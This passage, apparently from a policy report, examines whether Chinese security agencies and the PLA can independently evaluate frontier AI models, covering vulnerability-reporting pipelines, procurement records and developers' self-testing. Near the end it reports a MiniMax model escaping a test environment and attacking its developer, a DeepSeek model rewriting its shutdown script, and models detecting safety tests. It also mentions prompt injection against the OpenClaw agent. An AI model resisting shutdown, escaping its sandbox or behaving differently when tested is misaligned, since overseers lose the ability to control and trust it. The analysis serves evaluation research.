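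Cary and Del Rosso calculated from these membership rules that the companies employed at least 1,190 such researchers and gave the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year. The true numbers could be much higher, or somewhat lower if some companies did not meet the rules. Sheehan gives no details of the ministry's own testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

The Third Research Institute belongs to the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police. In 2024 the institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ant Group wrote a white paper on assessing the security of large models. BestHub's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released* highlights Ant's own testing platform. The institute was therefore learning about model testing partly from a company that builds models.

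Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, suggest that the police ministry received previously unknown security flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

CNCERT, the emergency response center under the internet regulator, handles cyber incidents and runs another database of software flaws. Its 2020 annual report ranked 26 partner companies by their ability to collect, analyze and discover flaws. A government would need a similar ranking of models to know which AI developer was ahead in hacking. CNCERT was grading teams of people, but it at least had a method and some practice in comparing rival firms.

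All three bodies have seats on TC260's AI safety group, so they have regular contact with people who test models.

### Flaws in an AI and an AI's skill at finding flaws

Testing an AI product for flaws is very different from measuring how well an AI finds flaws in other software. To test a product, a tester might hide an instruction in a web page and see whether an AI agent follows it and leaks its user's files. To measure an AI's ability to find flaws, the tester gives it software with known flaws, counts how many it can find or exploit, and gives other models the same tasks with the same computing budget.

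The results of a product's security tests may not reflect its model's skill, because both highly skilled and weak models can run inside either a well-protected product or one with many vulnerabilities.

Ordinary security work prepares an agency well for finding flaws in AI products. Measuring a model's skill also takes computing power and practice in elicitation, or getting the model to perform at its best. If the MSS knows of software flaws that nobody has published, it has an advantage over most testers, because it could use those flaws as test questions that no model has seen in training.

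At least one Chinese state body, CAICT, already tests AI agents on finding software flaws, although it is not a security agency. Tulongfeng, a system from the Chinese security company 360, was the first in the country to pass CAICT's evaluation, according to *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (徐, 2026). That account appears to come from the company and gives no score or pass mark. A pass would not show how Tulongfeng compares with its rivals, and the system's performance depends on 360's tools and data as well as the underlying model. Still, CAICT has tried to assess an AI's hacking skill, which its published safety results mostly do not cover.

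### The OpenClaw episode

The spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 shows how the agencies respond to an AI product they can examine freely. AI Safety in China describes the sequence:

- On February 5, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions.
- In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. It also warned about malicious plugins, known vulnerabilities and the agent's tendency to misread what users wanted.
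- A week later, the MSS published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", lobster being a nickname for OpenClaw. It warned that the agent could spread misinformation.
- TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely, and CAICT's industry alliance tested the security of cloud services that offered it.

The agencies reached a large audience. The name of the MSS manual received more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

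The episode is much weaker evidence of an ability to test frontier models. The warnings all concerned harm OpenClaw might do to its users or the public, and none included an estimate of how capable the models running it were. CNCERT may have done its own tests, but it could also have based much of its warning on already published research. Its warning came more than five weeks after the industry ministry's, which was fast enough for a consumer product but would be slow for a model that could attack networks.

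The agencies also knew where to look because OpenClaw was open-source and very popular. A developer's internal model would give them no such signal.

### How reports of flaws reach the MSS

The 2021 rule on reporting product flaws may provide another kind of signal. The internet regulator, the police ministry and the industry ministry issued it in July, and it took effect in September. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their own products, or in products they use, to the industry ministry within 48 hours of finding them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

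Cary and Del Rosso traced how a report can travel from a company to the intelligence service:

1. The company submits the flaw to a platform that the industry ministry operates. CAICT is one of four organizations that help oversee the platform.
2. The ministry passes the report to CNCERT and the police ministry, as the rule requires.
3. CNCERT shares reports with partner organizations through its own database. One of these partners is the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau.

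Cary told The Record that this was like making every American company report flaws to CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, and then telling the CIA and NSA to become partners in CISA's database. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the US congressional commission USCC, concluded that the MSS uses flaws submitted to the government in its espionage.

The duty seems to cover flaws in other organizations' software too. In 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after it failed to report a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used open-source software. This matters for AI because many of the flaws that models find are in code their developers did not write.

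### What the reports might reveal about a model

A developer that uses a new internal model to search popular software for flaws does not have to register the model, but it may have to report the flaws it finds. If one AI company suddenly reported hundreds of old and serious flaws, an official could reasonably suspect that it had a much better model, possibly months before the model's release.

A model can find enough software flaws for the ministry to notice. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. It is unknown whether Z.ai sent these flaws to the ministry or, if it did, how long before it announced the model.

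Officials appear to have examined some of the flaws that the company 360 says it found with AI. By April 2026, 360 had claimed close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, according to Insurance Journal (2026). By June it claimed 3,432, of which regulators had confirmed 105 as high-risk, according to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026). By November the total had passed 15,000.

These figures come from the company, and at least one of its claims is doubtful. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* notes that Microsoft credited researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding a Windows flaw that 360 said its AI had discovered. But if regulators did confirm 105 flaws, they have a better basis for judging 360's system than the public does.

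Counting flaws is a poor way to compare models, however. GLM-5.3 found about nine flaws per project, which would be about 90% of the flaws a skilled attacker could find if a typical project had ten, but only 9% if it had 100. The total also depends on how much computing power the developer used, how much people helped the model, and how carefully others had already checked the software.

The reports may also omit the most useful detail, which is whether an AI found the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso wrote in 2023 that the ministry's online form let users give the type of flaw and say whether it was already public, but they mentioned no question about AI. The ministry could easily add one, and may have done so since. Even then, a developer that never used its model to look for flaws would have nothing to report.

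A fairer comparison would have different models search the same software. China's competition to design new encryption standards has come close to this by accident. In September 2026, the organizers published 119 proposals for researchers worldwide to attack. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China compiled 556 findings from the first two months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). They credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical.

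A Z.ai model contributed to 56 of those 63 discoveries, and any official can read the report. Researchers chose which models to use and how long to run them, so Z.ai's apparent big lead over other Chinese developers may partly reflect its popularity. To turn the exercise into a capability evaluation, the state would need to run every model on the same proposals with the same budget and record failures as well as successes. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which used its own model to find weaknesses in three proposals, might be able to do this.

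### Judging Mythos from outside

Chinese agencies could openly test OpenClaw, but not Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. In July 2026, three months after Anthropic previewed it, Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organizations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

The government said little in public. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on May 7 about possible talks with the United States on AI, the ministry replied that there was "no information available at this time". But two anonymous sources familiar with the commerce ministry's meetings with AI companies told Reuters that the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos's potential to exploit software flaws and feared that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. Their accounts do not show whether any Chinese agency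 had made a technical assessment of the model.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports, based on unofficial exchanges between experts, that Chinese policymakers and companies were still mainly concerned with practical matters such as chip restrictions, model registration and content rules. Some Chinese experts also worried that the United States could use joint testing to spy on Chinese developers. If officials share this worry, China is unlikely to gain access to American models by offering access to its own.

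Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, was the most vocal Chinese judge of Mythos. In June, he warned that China's cybersecurity faced a second period of "one-way transparency", apparently meaning that the United States could see into Chinese networks while China could not see into American ones. He also said that Tulongfeng matched Mythos at finding flaws and surpassed it in some respects, but admitted that the basic abilities of Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind.

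Zhou had a commercial reason to make these claims, since 360 sells security products to the government. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, had examined the company's earlier claims in April and thought its AI was significant but did not yet appear to match Mythos's reasoning. Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up particular stages of the search for flaws, was a closer comparison.

High scores on CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws, are also inconclusive. Tulongfeng has since reproduced 99.4% of the flaws in it, leaving little room to measure further improvement. GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on CyberGym but did worse than Western models on other security tests.

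Chinese officials had some better evidence from abroad. CAISI's public July results showed how far GLM-5.2 was behind Mythos Preview. By November they had less need for Mythos itself, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 in British tests and the MSS could download it to study that level of hacking ability on its own computers.

### Is there a large secret testing program?

Nobody outside the Chinese government can say with confidence whether the MSS has a team that evaluates frontier models. It is also unknown which models any such team has tested, how much computing power it has, whether it has had access to an unreleased model, and whether it shares its results with other ministries.

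There are good reasons to suspect that a program exists. The MSS wants software flaws for espionage, so it has a strong motive to learn which models are best at finding them. It can download many of the best Chinese models and draw on more than a thousand specialists through the companies that supply its database. China has also run contests for automated hacking tools since 2017, and CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* argues that MSS hacking teams will benefit from the technology these contests produce.

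The MSS also has a record of hiding its work. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the ministry was delaying the publication of serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. The ministry then wiped the historical data from the website of its vulnerability database. Outsiders may still underestimate the ministry's technical arm. Recorded Future (2025) linked a research organization called BIETA to the former 13th Bureau and concluded that the bureau's remit was probably much broader than most people had recognized.

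But an agency can be very good at hacking without being good at measuring AI. The MSS may only need a model that finds useful security flaws, and would then have little reason to carefully compare every developer's models. Its specialists mostly work for private companies, and the best may be building AI tools for those companies instead of testing models for the state. The police institute's white paper with Ant suggests that at least one agency needed industry's help with model testing in 2024.

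Rivalry between agencies could weaken the system too. Cary and Del Rosso found that the industry ministry's compulsory database had undercut the older voluntary ones. CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. The drop may reflect greater secrecy, but Cary and Del Rosso also saw signs that the ministry was not passing reports on to the companies whose products were at risk. If the agencies handle ordinary flaws this badly, they may not combine their evidence about AI models well either.

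It is reasonable to presume that the MSS can test the hacking skill of open-weight models, and it would be surprising if it had not tried. There is much less reason to presume that it can rank developers' internal models, because even skilled testers need access to the models. Expertise in software flaws would also be little help in judging whether a model could design a pathogen or speed up AI research.

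## What can the People's Liberation Army test?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can run many of the best Chinese models on its own networks, and its researchers have published tests of some of them. These tests mostly assess whether a model suits a particular military job. No public evidence shows that the PLA has measured the full abilities of China's frontier models or ranked the companies that build them, although it would have good reasons to keep such work secret.

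### Who could do the testing

The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institution, has worked directly with language models. Haver's *Artificial Eyes* (2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that in June 2024 researchers from the academy and two civilian universities described adapting Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta, to analyze intelligence from public sources. The model was small even then, but adapting it meant training it further, which testers also need to know how to do to bring out a model's full ability.

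The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's leading technical university and built China's Tianhe supercomputers. Its researchers have designed ways to use language models to process satellite images and extract events from text. They have also published favorable comparisons of DeepSeek's models with foreign ones.

The PLA also has a formal system for testing new equipment. Rules in force since February 2022 require performance tests, trials in realistic combat conditions, and further assessment once units are using the equipment. This works well for a radar, which has a known purpose. A general-purpose AI model is harder to test because it may have abilities that nobody thought to look for. It is unclear whether the equipment testers have ever evaluated such a model.

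Since 2018, the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission has had rapid response groups that look for useful commercial technology and connect its makers with military users. The groups have been visibly active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. Asia Society thinks they give the PLA a direct way to track frontier AI. They might hear early that a company has an unusually good internal model, but they would need someone else to test the claim.

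The Science and Technology Commission and the Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons development, may already be familiar with some models through contractors. DataExa, a Chinese company that sells a "military large model", names both as customers. Haver found that DataExa probably built its product from several Chinese and foreign models, including Z.ai's and Meta's, so testing the product may reveal little about any one of them.

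### What the purchasing records show

The PLA publishes many of its requests for AI products, and these give the best public view of which models it wants. The largest study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), comes from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, then read a large subset themselves. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) draws on three years of notices.

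*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, found dozens of notices in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Cheung had analyzed several hundred tenders, but Reuters could not verify all of them, according to Taipei Times (2025). Reuters reported only about a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek that year, according to Taiwan News.

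The newest evidence comes from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the notices in the report.

| Source | Records | Commercial models the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related notices, 2023–2024 | Many kinds of AI, including language models |
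| Haver | Hundreds of likely references to generative AI, mostly since late 2023 | DeepSeek most often; also Z.ai's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen |
| Cheung and Lau | Several hundred tenders over six months of 2025 | DeepSeek |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related documents over three years | DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others |
| IANS, on the House report | Selected notices from October 2024 to July 2026 | GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |

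The PLA took up DeepSeek quickly. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the first notice mentioning the company appeared in February. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references, some to the same documents. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a newspaper report that the PLA was using DeepSeek for non-combat work and exploring combat uses.

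The range of models has since widened. In May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. All four model families had to work on an internal network without internet access.

These records show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether the products worked or units adopted them, and they leave out classified purchases.

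### What suppliers must prove

Some notices set precise targets. Probasco and colleagues give these examples:

- Cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million.
- Cameras that can detect people and small drones more than 3 kilometers away, and vehicles more than 10 kilometers away.
- A surveillance system that can track at least 350 vehicles at once.
- A system that can control more than 80 aircraft over distances greater than 200 miles.

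Such targets are easier to write than to check. If testers see no errors in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. To confirm a rate below one in 10 million, they would need about 30 million trials without an error. A computer could run that many on stored photographs, but testers couldn't run that many with real people walking past a camera. Most of the projects had small budgets and lasted only three to six months.

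The notices for language models are less exact and mostly list tasks. In August 2025, for example, a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, question answering, writing documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images. None of the notices these studies describe sets a minimum score for a language model's reasoning or hacking ability.

The PLA has come closest to a capability test in its requests for cyber ranges. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a range that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A July notice in the House report uses the same two terms. British and American testers used a similar simulated network to measure Kimi K3's hacking skill. The PLA wanted its ranges for training personnel, but it could also use them to have several models attempt the same attack and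 see how far each one got.

The PLA sometimes asks suppliers for the tests as well as the product. In one notice, it requested four models for detecting deepfakes and three benchmark datasets for the same task. A company that supplied both would be providing the tests for its own models.

### What PLA authors say about trusting AI

PLA researchers are open about the weaknesses of language models. In 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences warned that the limits of systems like ChatGPT could have catastrophic consequences in command and control. The team that adapted Meta's model concluded that existing models invented facts too often for direct use in intelligence work. Other academy researchers complained of biased values, unexplained answers and a shortage of suitable training data, partly because it is hard to train a model on state secrets.

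In November 2023, academy researchers advised the PLA to introduce generative AI gradually into scientific and technical intelligence and evaluate its effectiveness afterward. This may be sensible for a tool that summarizes foreign research papers, but it would be a poor way to discover that a model could attack networks without help, because units would already be using the model.

The published tests of DeepSeek have serious weaknesses. According to Cheung and Lau, NUDT researchers claimed in a paper that DeepSeek's design cut training energy by about 40% compared with GPT-4-class systems while matching their accuracy. Another Chinese paper put DeepSeek's size at about one-eighth of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or training energy, so both comparisons must depend on estimates.

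Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy reportedly considered R1 too large for small autonomous weapons and preferred the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full versions are the same size. Either the experts misunderstood the models, or Cheung and Lau confused the models with smaller versions in their summary.

PLA authors and defense institutes have also found problems. V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, for example by assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and that the samples were too small to support firm conclusions. If a model gives no dangerous orders in 30 trials, for example, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

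NUDT researchers proposed three layers of protection: federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. These could help prevent tampering or leaks, but they would not show how capable a model is or how often it makes bad decisions.

The PLA's newspaper has long maintained that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the PLA may no longer be able to keep its promise to leave people in charge. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA hopes AI will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. That makes good testing more important, since officers who need help with decisions may also struggle to notice when the AI is wrong.

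These authors may not speak for the PLA as a whole, but their criticisms show that some of its researchers can recognize a weak test. Haver treats the PLA's ability to judge its own experiments accurately as one of the main factors that will determine whether generative AI improves its intelligence work.

### A suitable model may not be the most capable

A test of whether a model is fit for a military job, such as translating intercepted messages, ends once the model does the job well enough, whereas a capability evaluation continues until it reaches the model's limits.

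Two models might translate equally well even if only one could also break into a defended network, and an officer buying a translator has no reason to test for that ability. The most capable model might also fail the officer's test because it is too slow, or too large to run on a drone.

The PLA's preference for DeepSeek in 2025 is poor evidence that it thought DeepSeek was ahead. PLA researchers valued the company's models because they needed less computing power and could run on Chinese chips. Anyone could also download the models and use them offline, which matters a lot to a military.

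PLA researchers working with American models have shown a similar interest in small, practical systems. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) explains that this technique, called distillation, produces smaller, specialized models that can run locally. The researchers could evidently get answers from some leading American models, and could have used the same access to test them.

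### What the PLA learns from running models itself

When the PLA runs an open-weight model on a military network, it has much of what it needs for an independent assessment. It controls both the model and the machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It can also write tests from classified material that is unlikely to be in any public model's training data.

A single laboratory could obtain the hardware for a basic test. In May 2025 a PLA research lab requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, for work with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,280 gigabytes in total. DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. If the lab got the chips, it could therefore run a much larger model than the two it named. A thorough evaluation would take more computing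 power, because testers have to run many long tasks several times.

However, using a model every day is not the same as testing it. A unit may run a small version to save money, or one that a contractor has altered, and a model without internet access cannot use online tools. Unless staff record failures and give every model the same tasks, they will mostly collect anecdotes. The project with four model families would be a good opportunity to compare models this way, but no public evidence shows that the PLA planned to.

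Even excellent tests of open-weight models would miss closed and internal ones. The PLA would learn which company had published the best weights, but another company might have a better model.

The PLA may have closer contact with at least one developer. The House report says that people associated with the First Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the Beijing headquarters of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) several times, most recently in August 2026. It says the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

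The public account does not describe what the visitors discussed. They may have seen an unreleased model, but they could also have been buying software or asking for technical support. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published. The committees also used the report to argue for tighter restrictions on Chinese models, which is a reason to be careful with this ambiguous finding.

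### What the purges may have cost

Xi Jinping's purges of the military have reached people who once ran its technology programs. The Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former head of the Equipment Development Department, for corruption in 2024. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu Guozhi from its list of academicians. Liu led the Science and Technology Commission from 2016 to 2021, when it set up the rapid response groups.

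Both men had left those posts years earlier, so their removal is weak evidence of who tests AI now. Asia Society found signs that the local rapid response groups had kept working despite the purges. The purges may have done more damage at senior levels, where someone has to approve the money for a new test program and persuade rival institutions to share their results.

Purges could also make researchers more reluctant to report bad news. Cheung and Lau note that Chinese sources present DeepSeek as a political achievement as well as a technical one, which makes it an awkward model to criticize. Even so, PLA authors had published sharp criticisms of it by 2025.

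## Must the state rely on developers' own evaluations and models?

The Chinese state can test the models that developers publish, but it probably depends on the developers for most of what it knows about newer ones. In four prominent cases from the second half of 2026, companies tested their own models or wrote their own rules for testing them, and there is no public sign that a Chinese state body checked the results. State testers may also need the companies' models as tools, because AI now does much of the test writing and grading. The state has ways to reduce both kinds of dependence, but none is enough alone.

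### What developers know and what they publish

A developer may have months of experience with a model before anyone else sees it. Its engineers can compare versions saved during training, and they know which prompts, tools and settings produce the best results. Triolo, Graylin and colleagues argue that a serious evaluator needs much of the same access, including to the saved versions, the software that runs the model and records of its internal activity. A tester who can only send questions to a chatbot doesn't have this access.

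Developers can still misjudge their own models. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its score on the ExploitBench hacking test was more than double its predecessor's. A company that skipped the test might have released the model without knowing how much this ability had grown.

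Chinese developers publish little about their safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

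The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, link such secrecy to official caution about AI risks. If they are right, officials may have seen results that the public has not. But officials would still be relying on DeepSeek's account of its own model unless they could repeat the tests.

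DeepSeek has also been more open than most of its rivals. In September 2025 it published peer-reviewed safety research on R1 and V3 in *Nature*, using both standard benchmarks and its own methods, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). Peer review can catch mistakes in a test's design, but R1 had been public for eight months when the paper appeared, so the paper could not have informed the decision to release it.

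### Four recent cases

The table shows who did the testing in each case and which outsiders are known to have examined the same developer's models.

| Case | Who tests | Main claim | Known outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Z.ai, then security partners it selected | Top score on one hacking benchmark | American and Japanese government institutes |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Moonshot | Changes to training reduced its hacking skill | UK AISI, after the weights became public |
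| DeepSeek's risk policy, December 2026 | DeepSeek | Its strongest models will face stricter release rules | Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model shortly before |
| MiniMax's M4, December 2026 | MiniMax | Among the best Chinese and open models | None |

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, less than a point above Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5's 78%.

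One of Z.ai's partners may have been a state institute, but neither Axios nor *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* names the partners. The delay gave the government a good opportunity to test GLM-5.3 itself. CAISI and UK AISI needed only a week for their limited assessment of Kimi K3, so a well-prepared Chinese team could have produced useful results before anyone could download the model.

Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The released model therefore failed twice as many of the test's tasks. UK AISI was testing this weakened model when it later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks. Only Moonshot can say how good the stronger version was, or whether it still exists.

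### DeepSeek's promise to test itself

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well safeguards work. DeepSeek sensibly separates the first two, because a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to poses a different risk from one that does.

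The policy sorts unreleased models into three tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes them as follows:

- An L1 model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the relevant area, and DeepSeek can release its weights after a normal safety assessment.
- An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading models that companies keep closed. It needs further risk analysis, safeguards and stricter approval.
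- An L3 model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release its weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety.

To apply these tiers, DeepSeek has to compare its unreleased model with the best public models from other companies. A government trying to spot a capability lead would want this comparison, and officials could ask to see the written records DeepSeek promises to keep for L3 models. The records would not cover rivals' internal models, so they could show that DeepSeek had passed every rival's public models but not that it was ahead.

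The result also depends on how much effort DeepSeek puts into testing its model. Suppose the best open model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 70%. DeepSeek's new model might solve 72% with good tools and plenty of time, which would put it in L3, but only 60% with a smaller budget, which would put it in L2. The model could therefore get the easier tier without anyone lying. It could also be placed too high, because DeepSeek can normally test its rivals' closed models only with their safeguards on, which may make those models look weaker than they are.

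DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve any release of L2 or L3 model weights. The committee has at least seven members from teams including management, security, legal and product, and may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. This separation is a useful protection, but both groups still work for DeepSeek. The policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis for the most capable models.

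刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found similar problems at American developers, whose safety frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. But DeepSeek's summary, as these outlets describe it, gives no role to a Chinese state evaluator.

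### MiniMax's M4 and a model nobody else can test

MiniMax's claims for M4 are the hardest of the four to judge. MiniMax (2026) places M4 among the best Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it examined, including coding, chip design and computer use. According to *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (Antipov, 2026), the company also admits that M4 is well behind the most advanced foreign models. That admission makes its other claims a little more credible, since it did not help to sell the model.

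MiniMax said that during testing and training, M4 found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and showed that it could break out of a closed test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax strengthened its defenses in response. It also restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to "a limited set of compliant domestic research institutions" (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which had good reason to mention any government check, since one would have reassured readers. It mentions none and describes the restrictions as the companies' own initiative.

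A state institute may be among the chosen institutions. If so, it could study M4's hacking skill more closely than the public can, but MiniMax would still have decided who got access and which version they received.

Two weeks before M4's launch, MiniMax described an internal research model that had broken several published encryption designs that had no known practical attack. Most were design competition entries or research proposals, and none was among the main standards that protect the internet. MiniMax has published the attack code but not the model. Researchers can apply by email for access to the model, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026).

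State cryptographers can check MiniMax's results themselves, because an attack either recovers the secret or fails. The code shows that the attacks work, which gives officials unusually good evidence that at least one Chinese company has a strong internal model. The code does not show how often the model failed, how much computing power it used or how much people helped it. Rivals may have equally good models and have chosen not to disclose them.

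### How an outside test can miss an ability

Even a tester with access to the right model can underestimate it. A common reason is weak elicitation, such as stopping the model too early or giving it poor tools. In one demonstration, MiniMax gave M4 an empty folder and 24 hours to build a web browser. The model used its tools more than 4,000 times and wrote 120,000 lines of code, according to Antipov. The browser passed a well-known compatibility test, though that does not mean it was ready for everyday use. A tester who stopped M4 after an hour would have seen an unfinished program and might have underestimated the model.

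Scarce computing power makes this worse, because difficult tasks often need many attempts. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no successes, and one who made ten would have had a 35% chance. A tester would have needed 29 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success.

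Testing a large model even once takes a lot of hardware. MiniMax's M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 2,740 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The sixteen Nvidia chips that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 would have had less than half that much memory in total. M4's unusual design also moves much of its working memory onto ordinary storage drives, so a state laboratory would probably need MiniMax's own software to run it efficiently.

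Developers face the same shortage of computing power. MiniMax reports that it uses 30 to 40% of its research and development computing power for evaluation and reinforcement learning combined, the latter being a form of training by trial and error. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. They have an interest in making this argument because they want the restrictions lifted, but a company short of chips could plausibly cut its safety tests before its training.

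Filters can also hide what a model does. In November 2026, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% of tests with them. These tests measured behavior and are weak evidence of skill, but the same problem affects capability tests. Officials who examine a chatbot for registration normally see it with its filters on. DeepSeek's new policy calls for testing models without these filters before releasing their weights.

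### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is another reason to be careful with test results. Neo Research, a Singapore safety laboratory, placed models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, then measured how often they recognized the test and changed their behavior. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives these rates:

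| Model | Developer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

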